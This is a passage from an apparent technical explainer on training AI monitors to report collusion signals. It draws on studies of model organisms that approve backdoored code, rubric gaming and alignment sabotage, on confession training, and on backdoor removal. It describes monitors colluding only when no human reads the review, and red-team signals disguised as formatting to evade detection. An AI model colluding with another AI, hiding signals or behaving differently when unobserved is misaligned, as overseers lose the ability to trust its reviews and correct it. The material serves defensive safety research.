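A monitor that already reviews work well may not adopt these rules, even if the data has gaps. The best evidence comes from *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026), which trained two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to misbehave in five ways and to approve the same misbehaviour when they reviewed it. The researchers then retrained these monitors on examples of one kind of misbehaviour, in which the policy games a scoring rubric instead of doing good work. The monitors colluded without needing a signal, but some of their collusion depended on a condition that has the same role in the data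 as a signal. For instance, they approved gamed work only if the context suggested that no human would read the review.

The tests covered four combinations for each behaviour. For hidden backdoors in code, they included backdoored and clean programs in Python, where the monitor colluded, and in C++, where it did not. The retraining data contained 300 gamed submissions without human oversight, 343 sound submissions without oversight and 290 sound submissions with oversight, but no gamed submissions with oversight.

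Supervised fine-tuning used only the 300 gamed submissions, so every training example ended with a flag. The monitors' average accuracy on control items still stayed within five percentage points of its earlier level, so they had not learned to flag everything. In a separate medical test, however, the fine-tuned Llama monitors caught only about 60% of wrong answers credited to another person, down from 96%. These answers were flawed but lacked the condition for collusion, a combination missing from the retraining data. Another method used the same submissions and mostly avoided this drop, so the missing combination cannot fully explain it.

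The data set also needs innocent text that resembles a signal. If one signal is a blank line before the last paragraph, the innocent examples should include documents with blank lines elsewhere. Otherwise the monitor may learn to report any unusual spacing. Innocent text sometimes contains exactly the same feature as a signal. For example, functions in alphabetical order could be a signal or the result of a formatting tool. No monitor could label every such case correctly from the text alone, so it can only estimate the probability of a signal, and the developer has to decide how high that probability must be for the monitor to report it.

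### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training alternates between finding signals that the monitor misses and training the monitor on them. For the reports, the objective is

min over θ of { max over s in S of E[ℓ(θ; s(x), report)] + λ E[ℓ(θ; x, no report)] }

Here θ is the monitor's parameters, S is the set of signals that the red team can produce, and x is an output without a signal. E is the average over outputs, and ℓ is the loss for a given correct answer. The maximum picks the signal on which the monitor does worst, and the minimum adjusts the monitor to do better on it. The second term, with weight λ, discourages reports on innocent outputs. This formula omits the separate loss that the verdict needs.

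The maximum is outside the average because a policy and monitor need a convention, one signal that they can use in many outputs. If the maximum were inside the average, the red team could choose a different mark for every output. Many of those marks might fool the monitor once but be useless as a convention.

The set S also needs limits, because if the red team could leave x unchanged, the correct answer for the same text would be "report" in one term and "no report" in the other. The acceptance test from the previous section prevents this, because an unchanged output has no effect on a reader that knows about the signal. A developer could admit a candidate to S only if its strength is above, say, 30 percentage points and the mark is rare in innocent work.

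No red team can search S completely, so real training only approximates the maximum. One round might go as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The developer freezes the monitor, and the red team proposes 400 candidates. Sixty pass the acceptance test.
2. The monitor reads 50 marked outputs for each of the 60. It reports nearly all the marks from 35 candidates and fewer than half of those from the other 25.
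3. The developer fills the four cells for these 25 signals, using new programs, and adds innocent text that resembles them.
4. It mixes in examples from earlier rounds and trains the monitor.
5. It tests the new monitor on fresh outputs with the 25 signals, on signals from earlier rounds, and on innocent work.
6. The red team studies the signals that the monitor still misses and proposes new candidates.

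The developer trains the monitor on the 25 hardest signals, not just the hardest one, because a monitor trained on a single signal per round may learn the latest and forget the others. Repeating old examples also helps limit forgetting. Rivera and colleagues did this when they taught their models five behaviours one after another, repeating 15% of the examples from each earlier phase. The attacker also has to keep adapting, as in GPT-Red's self-play, or the later rounds will only repeat the earlier ones.

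### Four losses

Rivera and colleagues compared four ways of training a monitor on written reviews. In the formulas below, x is a prompt that shows flawed work, y⁺ is an honest review that flags it, and y⁻ is a collusive review that approves it. π(y|x) is the probability that the monitor writes review y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before retraining. For a monitor trained to report signals, the honest review would also report the signal, and in the collusive review the monitor would recognise the signal and approve the work.

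Supervised fine-tuning trains the monitor to reproduce the honest reviews. If the review has T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln π(y⁺ₜ | x, the tokens before t)

A token that the monitor gives a 2% probability adds about 3.9 to the sum, while a token it gives 90% adds about 0.1. Training therefore changes the monitor most where it would have written something else. This method doesn't require any collusive reviews.

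Direct preference optimization uses both reviews of the same work and trains the monitor to prefer the honest one:

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. Rivera and colleagues used β = 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the logarithm of the honest review's probability rises by 10 and that of the collusive review falls by 10, the loss drops to about 0.13. It would drop by the same amount if the two logarithms fell by 5 and 25 respectively, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Training can thus make the monitor less likely to write either review, and it may instead write something it was not trained on.

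Negative preference optimization makes the collusive reviews less likely. Rivera and colleagues added a second term, which trains the monitor on honest reviews y_c of sound submissions x_c so that it does not forget how to review ordinary work:

L = (2/β) ln( 1 + (π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))^β ) + λ NLL(y_c|x_c)

NLL is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, and λ was 2. The push against the collusive review is proportional to σ(β ln(π/π₀)), so it weakens as the review becomes less likely. This is meant to avoid damaging the model, but if β is too large, the push fades too soon. The reviews averaged roughly 460 tokens, so a fall of only 0.22 in log-probability per token lowers the whole review's log-probability by about 100. At that point σ is 0.00005 if β is 0.1, but 0.27 if β is 0.01. In a pilot run with β = 0.1, the push disappeared after one update, so the researchers used 0.01. The method shows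 the monitor which review to avoid, but doesn't show it an honest review of the flawed work.

Contrastive weight steering fine-tunes two copies of the monitor, one on the honest reviews and one on the collusive reviews. If these runs change the parameters by Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, the new monitor is

θ_new = θ + α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)

with α = 1 in the experiment. Changes that both runs make, such as adapting to the subject of the submissions, should mostly cancel out, which leaves the difference between honesty and collusion. The method takes two training runs, and one of them produces a model that has had extra practice at colluding. A developer should guard that copy or delete it.

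The quality of the paired reviews matters for every method that uses them. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote both kinds. For the honest reviews, it had the right verdict in advance and quoted at least three passages from the submission before concluding. The two reviews of each submission had similar lengths but different formats. All 300 collusive reviews followed a four-step template, but only 13 of the honest ones did, so the monitors may have partly learned to avoid the template. A developer training on signals can prevent this by using one format for both kinds of review. The honest review should also quote the mark and give its position so that a program can check the report.

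Each method ran for 15 updates, with 60 honest or collusive reviews per update, or 60 pairs for direct preference optimization. This is a small amount of training. The four methods differed in how much they reduced collusion that the training data did not cover, which the next section discusses.

### The reward for reporting

Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a model answer, so the developer has to decide what a report is worth. Let R be the reward for a correct report, C the cost of a false one and M the cost of missing a signal. If the monitor thinks there is a signal with probability p, its expected score is

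- pR − (1 − p)C if it reports, and
- −pM if it stays silent.

Reporting gives the higher score when p(R + C + M) > C, that is, when

p > C / (C + R + M)

With R = 10, C = 5 and M = 35, the threshold is 5/50, or 10%. At p = 20%, a report scores −2 on average and silence scores −7, so reporting is better even though the report will probably be wrong. At p = 5%, a report averages −4.25 and silence −1.75, so silence is better. If the developer did not penalize misses (M = 0), the threshold would rise to 5/15, or about 33%.

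Equivalently, the monitor should report when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed C/(R + M). This means the developer accepts up to (R + M)/C false alarms for each true report. The monitor in the introductory section, which raised about 125 false alarms for every true one, would be worth heeding only if R + M exceeded about 125 times C.

The probability also has to reflect how common signals are in real work. In a data set with equal cells, half the outputs carry a signal, but in deployment it might be one in 1,000. If a monitor trained on the equal cells gives a 99% probability that an output carries a signal, the odds are 99 to 1. To correct for the rarer signals, the developer divides those odds by 999, which lowers the probability to about 9%. Under the scores above, the monitor should not report a signal at that probability. The developer can make this correction after training if the monitor gives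 a probability and not just a yes or no.

During training, the developer can penalise misses because the red team knows where it put the marks. In deployment, most misses go unnoticed. Suppose the monitor also gains B from helping the policy, and the developer discovers a miss with probability q. A monitor that is certain about a signal and tries to maximise its score will report it only if R + qM > B. With the numbers above and B = 20, it would report every such signal in training, where q = 1 and the left side is 45. If q is 0.1 in deployment, the left side falls to 13.5 and the monitor would not report. Training might still create a habit of reporting that persists when nobody is scoring the monitor, but the reward alone cannot guarantee this, particularly in a model that can distinguish training from deployment.

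The monitor could also game the scoring rule. If it received R for any report that included the right mark, it could list 50 possible marks for every output. The developer should subtract C for each wrong mark in the list.

### The comparison with leniency for cartels

Competition law has long rewarded conspirators for reporting one another. Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Under the US Justice Department's *Leniency Policy*, the first company to disclose its part in a cartel and cooperate can avoid prosecution, along with its cooperating staff. Each member therefore has a reason to report before the others.

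The Justice Department also pays outsiders and employees for information. According to its *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the first such reward, $1 million, went in January 2026 to someone who had reported bid-rigging at an online auction site for used cars. Rewards can range from 15% to 30% of the money collected.

A monitor that already colludes is like a cartel member, while one that has only noticed a signal is more like a whistleblower. An auditor who covers up for a company's managers may be a closer comparison for both kinds of monitor. *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, a review of the economics, lists collusion between auditors and managers among the offences to which its lessons may apply.

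There is reasonable evidence that such schemes work on people. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested a model of cartel behaviour against 20 years of US indictments and found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. In a laboratory experiment, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* found that leniency discouraged people from forming cartels but made the surviving cartels more stable. When the experimenters paid rewards for reports, prices fell to the competitive level. If this result carried over to AI monitors, a developer would do better to reward a monitor for reporting, with a positive R, than merely to forgive it.

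In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose letting the first agent to report collusion keep its rewards, while later reports earn less. They also suggest separate whistleblower agents that receive a bounty when an overseer confirms a report. They acknowledge several problems, some of which are worse when the monitor and policy share a model.

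Leniency depends on each member fearing that another will report first. Companies have separate owners and profits, but two copies of one model may have the same aims and make the same choice in the same situation. If neither would report the other, neither has reason to fear being reported. A threat of future punishment also does little to deter a model whose developer can reset it or replace it with a modified copy. Idowu and colleagues call this the problem of identity fluidity.

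The comparison also assumes that the conspirators know they are colluding. A model may have learned to approve work with certain features without representing this as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) similarly distinguishes prices that stay high because competitors punish anyone who undercuts from prices that stay high because AI agents misread their market. Only the first is an enforced cartel, and the two need different remedies. Leniency is designed to break agreements, so it is less useful against a habit that two copies of a model share. Training on signals might still change the habit, because it changes the monitor's response directly and does not rely on fear of a partner.

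Idowu and colleagues warn that agents rewarded for reporting collusion could take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Similarly, a policy that benefited from its monitor's score could leave harmless signals for the monitor to find. The policy's training should therefore never depend on how many signals the monitor reports.

However, signals may be easier to verify than collusion in general. Idowu and colleagues point out that human whistleblowers can hand over documents, while an AI agent's account may be vague and hard to check. If a monitor quotes a mark, the developer can test the report by removing the mark to see whether another reader's verdict changes, and by looking for the same mark in the policy's earlier work.

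### Models that report on themselves

Researchers have not yet shown that a monitor can learn to report collusion signals in general, but three studies have each used a different kind of training to teach models to report their own misconduct.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when a system message requests one (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score is kept separate from the answer's score, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

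In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it isn't the share of misbehaviour that the model failed to confess. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%. OpenAI attributes nearly all the failures to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

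In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to trick the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. According to OpenAI, telling the truth was an easier way to score well than inventing a convincing story. The experiments were small, and confessions don't prevent the misbehaviour.

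In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report their own misconduct while it was happening, which they call self-incrimination. They placed agents in 45 artificial environments, each with an ordinary task from a user and instructions to pursue a hidden side task. A labeller that knew about the side task marked each action that contributed to it, and the researchers inserted a call to a reporting tool beside each marked action. They then fine-tuned the agents on about 400 contrasting pairs of records of these runs per model.

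The tests used 15 new environments, where the agents typically took about twice as many steps as in training. The main measure, the share of attempts in which an attack succeeded undetected, fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never used the tool when behaving well. On average, self-incrimination did better than a separate GPT-4.1 monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate, even after the researchers had trained the monitor on the same material. The monitor missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that the agents themselves reported.

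Lee and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5, rewrite the agents' instructions to defeat each defence. Describing the side task as routine compliance work reduced the number of reports. Mixing harmful actions with many harmless ones made them harder for the separate monitor to find. The two defences together were hardest to defeat, because instructions that defeated one usually did not defeat the other. A signal monitor could similarly fail to report a mark that the policy presented as an ordinary formatting convention.

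Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used much simpler training. They made 770 examples from 385 school-level questions, pairing each question once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to make occasional mistakes as well as to admit them.

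They tested it on four long tasks in which it had a hidden objective and orders to keep the objective secret, such as booking a particular airline despite higher prices. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a secret objective. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that were correct) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained model scored 0.98. The untrained model never admitted its objective and scored 0. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. The model still pursued its objectives after training. Its compliance with system instructions that conflicted with a user's request fell from 72% to 61%. Because the instruction to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, some of the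 improvement may come from lower compliance rather than greater honesty, although Li and colleagues think it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

In follow-up experiments, the model no longer revealed any details of its objectives when the researchers trained it only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied by someone else. Reversing 10% of the admissions also weakened the effect. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers used questions on which the model was confidently mistaken and labelled its answers by the facts instead of by what it believed. This suggests that the developer should check that the monitor can recognise a mark before training it to report one, because otherwise it may learn to guess.

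A training prompt that told the model to admit factual mistakes made it less likely to reveal hidden objectives later, probably because the model learned to follow that instruction rather than to be honest in general. A developer could therefore leave the instruction to report signals out of some training prompts and compare the results.

### Sam Marks's reservations

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose group has run similar experiments, considers honesty training promising but doubts some explanations of why it works. In his view, training on honest answers makes a model more honest only if it would otherwise have lied in that situation. In the study of factual questions, GPT-4.1 already answered honestly when asked about a mistake. This would explain why training on the admissions alone did so little, and why the effect depended on first teaching the model to give false answers.

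In experiments by Marks's group, self-report training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% in five settings unlike the training data, including three where researchers had trained the model to lie. The group had less success with reserving a part of the output for honesty. Models lied there about the same things they lied about elsewhere, and the format did no better than general honesty training. Marks still expects someone to make the idea work.

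Marks is also unsure that OpenAI's confession training made the model more honest. The tests encouraged bad behaviour but did not clearly pressure the model to lie about it afterwards, and GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well before this training. OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the confessions they analysed from the model before or after training. Marks first suspected that the model had learned its grader's preferences, but he withdrew this after the researchers explained that the tests used different grading instructions. He now thinks it more likely that the trained model checks its work more thoroughly. The researchers agree that thoroughness may explain the gains but do not rule out an improvement in honesty.

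The same doubt applies to a signal monitor. An ordinary monitor that misses a signal has probably failed to notice it, so training will teach it to notice more. This is useful, but it is little evidence that a colluding monitor would become willing to report. To train that willingness, the developer needs cases in which the monitor recognises a signal and doesn't report it. The developer can look for them by asking the monitor separately whether each text contains a mark, then comparing its answers with its reports. If the monitor finds the mark in 80 of 100 texts when asked, but reports only 50 of those 80 during normal monitoring, the other 30 are worth examining. In some of them, the monitor will have failed to report the mark because it wasn't prompted to look for it, not because it was hiding it, so the developer should repeat the comparison with marks that have no use as signals.

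### Reporting another model's message

Reporting a collusion signal takes more than admitting one's own fault, which often requires only that a model be honest about something it knows. A monitor has to notice the signal, recognize that it may be a message, and then report it. The signal's meaning also depends on the policy that produced it, so an honest monitor may conclude that a list in alphabetical order contains no message.

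Li and colleagues measured part of this difference. They showed their trained model the records of tasks that the untrained GPT-4.1 had carried out and questioned it as if it had done them. Its F1 score on the question about secret objectives fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and it became more likely to be misled by a false objective that the researchers had supplied as a cover story. The drop is fairly small, but each task's instructions stated the hidden objective. A collusion signal comes with no such explanation, so a monitor's score would probably fall further.

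Training that makes a model willing to expose itself may not make it willing to expose another copy, especially if it is inclined to help its peers, as some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were. But colluding agents do not always protect each other when asked. In an exploratory experiment in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents running on GPT-6-Luna had learned to approve work without seeing the log they needed to check it. They approved in 50 of 60 verdicts, compared with 5 of 60 for agents whose memory the researchers had wiped. Yet when an auditor asked, they said the log had not arrived, and none covered for its partner. The test used only ten saved histories of one model, and nobody had trained the agents to keep the arrangement secret.

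A developer can narrow the gap by having the monitor also report on itself. After each verdict, the developer could ask the monitor whether anything besides the quality of the work influenced its decision, and reward the answer separately, as OpenAI does with confessions. A colluding monitor would then have to conceal its own reasons as well as the policy's signal. The developer can check the answers in training by removing the mark and seeing whether the verdict changes. If the verdict changes but the monitor reported no influence, the developer has found a case to train on, even if it cannot tell whether the monitor was lying or did not know.

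## Testing the monitor on kinds of signal it has never seen

A developer can keep some kinds of signal, called held-out families, out of training. Testing the monitor on them helps estimate how it would respond to a signal the red team never thought of.

### Holding out whole families

Holding out individual signals from training is not enough to test whether a monitor can catch new kinds of signal. If the training data includes 40 swaps of one near-synonym for another, a monitor that has learned to look for unusual word choices will probably catch a 41st too, but that is little evidence that it would catch a signal hidden in the layout.

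In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much worse detectors of malicious prompts perform on data sets they weren't trained on, using 18 data sets with 105,000 prompts in all. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Fomin scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When training and testing both included prompts from every data set, the detector on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996. When Fomin left one data set out of training and tested the detector on it, the score fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

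Many of the data sets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. Data sets with both kinds of prompt also showed a gap. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also warns that near-perfect accuracy on familiar data gives an overly optimistic view of such detectors. A red team's signals can cause the same problem. If one program inserts all the marks into one collection of code, the monitor may learn patterns specific to that program or the style of that collection. The developer should therefore test the monitor on a held-out family of signals, inserted into new work by a different tool.

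Detectors of hidden messages in images can fail even more sharply on unfamiliar methods. In *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a detector trained on one hiding method scored 0.83 on that method and 0.08 on another. Detectors for hidden text often learned features specific to one method instead of features common to hidden messages. Images differ from text and code, but learning to notice one family of signals may likewise not help a monitor notice another.

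*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an encouraging result for a detector of attempts to extract a model's confidential instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family without a false alarm. However, all four families have the same goal, so a detector can look for attempts to reach it. Collusion signals also share a purpose, but that purpose isn't visible in a blank line or an unusual synonym. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the detector might have done well partly by recognising that pool.

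To test a monitor for signals in this way, the developer trains one copy for each family, leaving that family out, and tests the copy on it. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Family left out of training | Recall on that family |
|---|---|
| Word choice | 90% |
| Rewriting | 85% |
| Layout | 80% |
| Code structure | 75% |
| Generated text | 10% |

The average over families is 68%. If 90% of the red team's list consists of word-choice signals and the other families share the rest equally, the average over signals is about 87%. Neither average shows how well the monitor would detect a policy that uses generated text. The lowest figure is the most useful for judging how the monitor would do against a policy that can choose its signal, though the monitor could do even worse on a family that nobody has named.

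The number of families and signals matters more than the number of test outputs. Testing on a thousand programs with the same mark measures precisely how well the monitor detects that one signal, but gives very little information about the rest of its family. The developer should set the reporting threshold before the test and measure false alarms at the same threshold.

A family of signals is no longer held out once the monitor's results on it influence training. If the red team sees that the monitor misses layout signals and adds similar ones to the next round, the developer needs another family for the final test. It is therefore worth keeping at least one family away from the people who train the monitor, so that the deployed version can train on all the others and still be tested on a kind of signal it has never seen.

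### Noticing a signal and being willing to report it

A monitor has to notice a new signal before it can report it, and then it has to be willing to do so. If it notices a share n of the signals and reports a share w of those it notices, its recall is

recall = n × w

The share that it notices and keeps quiet about is n × (1 − w). The table shows how two kinds of training could change an imaginary monitor's response to a held-out family:

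| | Notices (n) | Willing (w) | Reports | Notices but stays silent | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| After training that raises willingness | 70% | 90% | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| After training that raises noticing | 95% | 20% | 19% | 76% | 5% |

In the second row, recall is still only 63%, but the monitor fails to report far fewer of the signals it notices. When it misses a signal, the developer gets no warning about the policy, but the monitor also can't approve bad work in response to that signal. In the last row, the monitor is more dangerous than before because it now recognises more signals on which it could collude, although the slight rise in recall, taken alone, would make the training look like a small success.

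This distinction gives a reason to be optimistic about training on invented signals. A monitor that approves bad work because of a signal has already noticed the signal, so for these signals, which matter most, n is 1 and recall equals w. The developer only has to make the monitor willing to report the codes it knows, without teaching it a code that no outsider knows. Willingness may also carry over from one family of signals to another more easily than the ability to notice them.

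The argument applies only to monitors that would collude. An honest monitor that does not know a signal has no special reason to notice it, so it may do badly on a held-out family. Its score, whether low or high, would not show whether the defence works, because a colluding monitor would know the signal and a test on an honest monitor mainly measures n.

To measure w, the developer needs a monitor that can recognize the signal and has some reason not to report it. The easiest way is to describe a layout signal in the monitor's instructions and ask it to approve work that carries the mark, as in the red team's acceptance test. If a monitor trained only on word choice and code structure still reports the layout signal, its training has overcome the request. However, this tests whether the monitor refuses an improper request, not whether it gives up an inclination of its own. (The next section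 covers the related problem of detectors that merely read such instructions.) A more demanding test would use a model organism that has learned to act on signals from two families. The developer would train it to report one family and test whether it also reports the other.

The developer can also check whether the monitor noticed a mark without asking it, since it might deny noticing, by comparing its verdicts on the same programs with and without the mark. Suppose a monitor approves 10% of flawed programs without the mark and 60% with it. The mark must have influenced the verdict on at least 50% of the programs. If the monitor reported the mark in only 5%, it acted on the mark without reporting it in at least 45%.

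Even then, the monitor may not "notice" the signal in the sense the argument requires. If it approves a certain layout out of habit, it may have nothing to report. Consistency training might still remove the layout's effect on its decisions.

### Correcting one collusion out of five

The best evidence that willingness carries over comes from the Llama and Qwen model organisms of Rivera and colleagues, which had learned to commit five kinds of misbehaviour and to approve them as monitors:

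- wrong answers to anatomy questions, which the monitor approved when an AI had supposedly given them;
- hidden backdoors in Python code;
- work that gamed a scoring rubric;
- bad advice on AI safety research, which the researchers call alignment sabotage;
- distances in furlongs, a harmless habit with no bearing on safety.

The researchers first trained the models on about 310 million tokens of text, mostly invented documents that described a fictional assistant, ATLAS-9, and presented its behaviour as normal. They then trained the models on example conversations. They ran this second stage three times for each model, with different random seeds, which gave six organisms.

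The experiment simulates a developer who has caught the monitor approving gamed work but knows nothing about the other four behaviours. The developer retrains the monitor on 300 honest reviews of gamed work, using one of the four methods in the previous section. The researchers then test the monitor on the other four behaviours in nine prompt formats, including a haiku, that neither the collusion training nor the retraining used.

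Before retraining, the monitors approved 91% of the misbehaviour on those four tasks. Three of the methods reduced this to between 14% and 20%, averaged over the three seeds of each model, although individual seeds ranged from 10% to 32%. Direct preference optimization reduced it only to 27% on Llama and 46% on Qwen.

The researchers trained the same organisms on 300 unrelated conversations to test whether any further training would have reduced collusion. Collusion stayed at 93% on Qwen but fell to 56% on Llama. Some of Llama's improvement may have come from disrupting a fragile behavior, but the results on Qwen are harder to explain this way.

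The ordinary models, which had never learned to collude, missed 18% of the same misbehaviour on Llama and 25% on Qwen, so the corrected monitors did about as well as honest ones on average. But the corrected monitors could still be colluding in some cases, because the ordinary models struggled with some of the strange formats, while the organisms had practised these tasks and were usually more accurate on the control items. On formats the ordinary models could handle, they missed no more than 9%.

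The remaining collusion was also uneven. Contrastive weight steering left 44% collusion on furlongs for Llama. Supervised fine-tuning left between 42% and 50% on alignment sabotage for Qwen and on medical answers for Llama. Direct preference optimization left 73% on medical answers and 65% on backdoors for Qwen. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the monitor still approved nearly half the misbehaviour of one kind.

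A method's success on the behaviour the developer had caught poorly predicted its success on the other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and contrastive weight steering all led the monitors to flag 98–99% of gamed work, but they removed 81%, 58% and 83% of the collusion on the other tasks, respectively.

The researchers also tried training data with no examples of the collusion they had caught. One set contained only honest reviews of sound work, and another contained general honesty exercises in which instructions pressured the model to misstate a fact. In the table, the figures for remaining collusion are averages over the three seeds of each model, and the others are averages over both models.

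| Training data | Method | Collusion removed on other tasks | Collusion remaining, Llama / Qwen | Accuracy on control items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reviews of gamed work | Supervised fine-tuning | 81% | 19% / 18% | 92% |
| | Direct preference optimization | 58% | 27% / 46% | 90% |
| | Contrastive weight steering | 83% | 17% / 14% | 92% |
| | Negative preference optimization | 81% | 16% / 20% | 91% |
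| Honest reviews of sound work only | Supervised fine-tuning | 78% | 27% / 15% | 91% |
| General honesty exercises | Supervised fine-tuning | 72% | 19% / 30% | 88% |
| | Direct preference optimization | 83% | 19% / 14% | 82% |
| | Contrastive weight steering | 37% | 66% / 53% | 92% |

The 78% reduction from reviews of sound work is surprising because every one of those reviews ended in approval. The monitor was trained only to approve good work, yet it became less likely to approve bad work. The reviews may have taught it a routine of examining the work and giving a verdict, which displaced its routine of deciding whether to cover for the author. A developer can collect such reviews without having caught any collusion, and including them in training carries little risk. The reduction also makes the main result weaker evidence than it seems that the monitors learned something about collusion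 from the one example they were shown.

The results on alignment sabotage bear directly on the distinction between noticing and willingness. Rivera and colleagues counted an approval as collusion only if the monitor's written reasoning identified the sabotage, and separately counted all approvals:

| Monitor | All approvals, Llama / Qwen | Approvals after recognising the sabotage, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
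| Ordinary model | 79% / 71% | 14% / 12% |
| Organism before retraining | 94% / 100% | 94% / 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4% / 43% | 2% / 42% |
| After contrastive weight steering | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| After negative preference optimization | 14% / 14% | 1% / 6% |

The ordinary models approved most of the sabotage because they did not recognise it, whereas the organisms recognised nearly all of it and approved it anyway. After contrastive weight steering, the organisms approved none of it, which made them far better at catching sabotage than the ordinary models. As the hopeful argument predicts, learning to cover for sabotage had evidently taught them to recognise it, and the steering then changed how they responded to it.

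Negative preference optimization shows why the developer should look at both columns. On Llama, it left the rate of approvals with stated recognition at only 1%, but the overall approval rate at 14%. The monitors may have stopped recognising some of the sabotage, or may have recognised it without saying so. Either would look like an improvement if the developer counted only approvals with stated recognition.

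These monitors needed no signal from the policy, so the experiment tests whether honesty generalizes from one subject to another, but not whether a monitor would report an unfamiliar signal. A monitor that acts on signals would also have to reveal the code, and nobody knows whether it would do so as readily.

All five behaviours also belonged to one fictional assistant and shared the same parameters, which may have helped the correction spread. The researchers installed them by direct training, so collusion that arises in some other way could be harder to correct. On one Llama organism, the correction lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 25 percentage points with contrastive weight steering and by 18 with direct preference optimization. Rivera and colleagues are more confident in the direction of their results than in the details.

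### Removing one trigger out of eight

A study of backdoors is more closely related to signals, although it involves no monitors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave in a certain way when its input contains a trigger. A monitor that approves any program with a certain mark has a backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to ignore one trigger would also make it ignore others.

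Bouger and colleagues used eight triggers, each a sequence of three unusual words, in four classes of two. One class switched the model's output to French or German, another made it describe something positive or negative, and a third made it write in capitals or in lower case. The fourth made it produce a fixed sentence giving its name as Bob or Alice. They used six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Gaperon's developers had deliberately given it the French and German backdoors during its original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later.

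To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 updates on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger and left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then measured how often each of the eight triggers still worked.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, and so did removing the capitals backdoor or the lower-case backdoor. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost untouched. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect, so the model was not simply forgetting. On the larger Gaperon model, removing one language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the model had learned much later, weakened both.

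Bob and Alice, the backdoors that produce fixed sentences, still worked nearly every time after other backdoors were removed, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change of behaviour does. This could be a problem for monitoring, since an approval is a short, fixed output and may resemble a fixed sentence more than a switch to French. That comparison is speculative, though, because a monitor usually reasons about the work before giving its verdict.

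To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how different removals change a model's activations. They take texts that contain trigger b and measure how far each component of the model (an attention head or another block of the network) shifts when they remove backdoor b. They then measure the shifts on the same texts when they remove a different backdoor, b′. If d_b(ℓ) and d_b′(ℓ) are the average shifts in component ℓ, the distance between the two removals is

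CASD = Σ |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|, summed over all components ℓ.

Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) adds up the differences, component by component, between the shifts caused by removing two backdoors. Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German backdoor shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same texts, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing the Bob backdoor shifts them by 0, 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0. The shifts from removing the German backdoor are therefore much closer to those needed to remove the French one.

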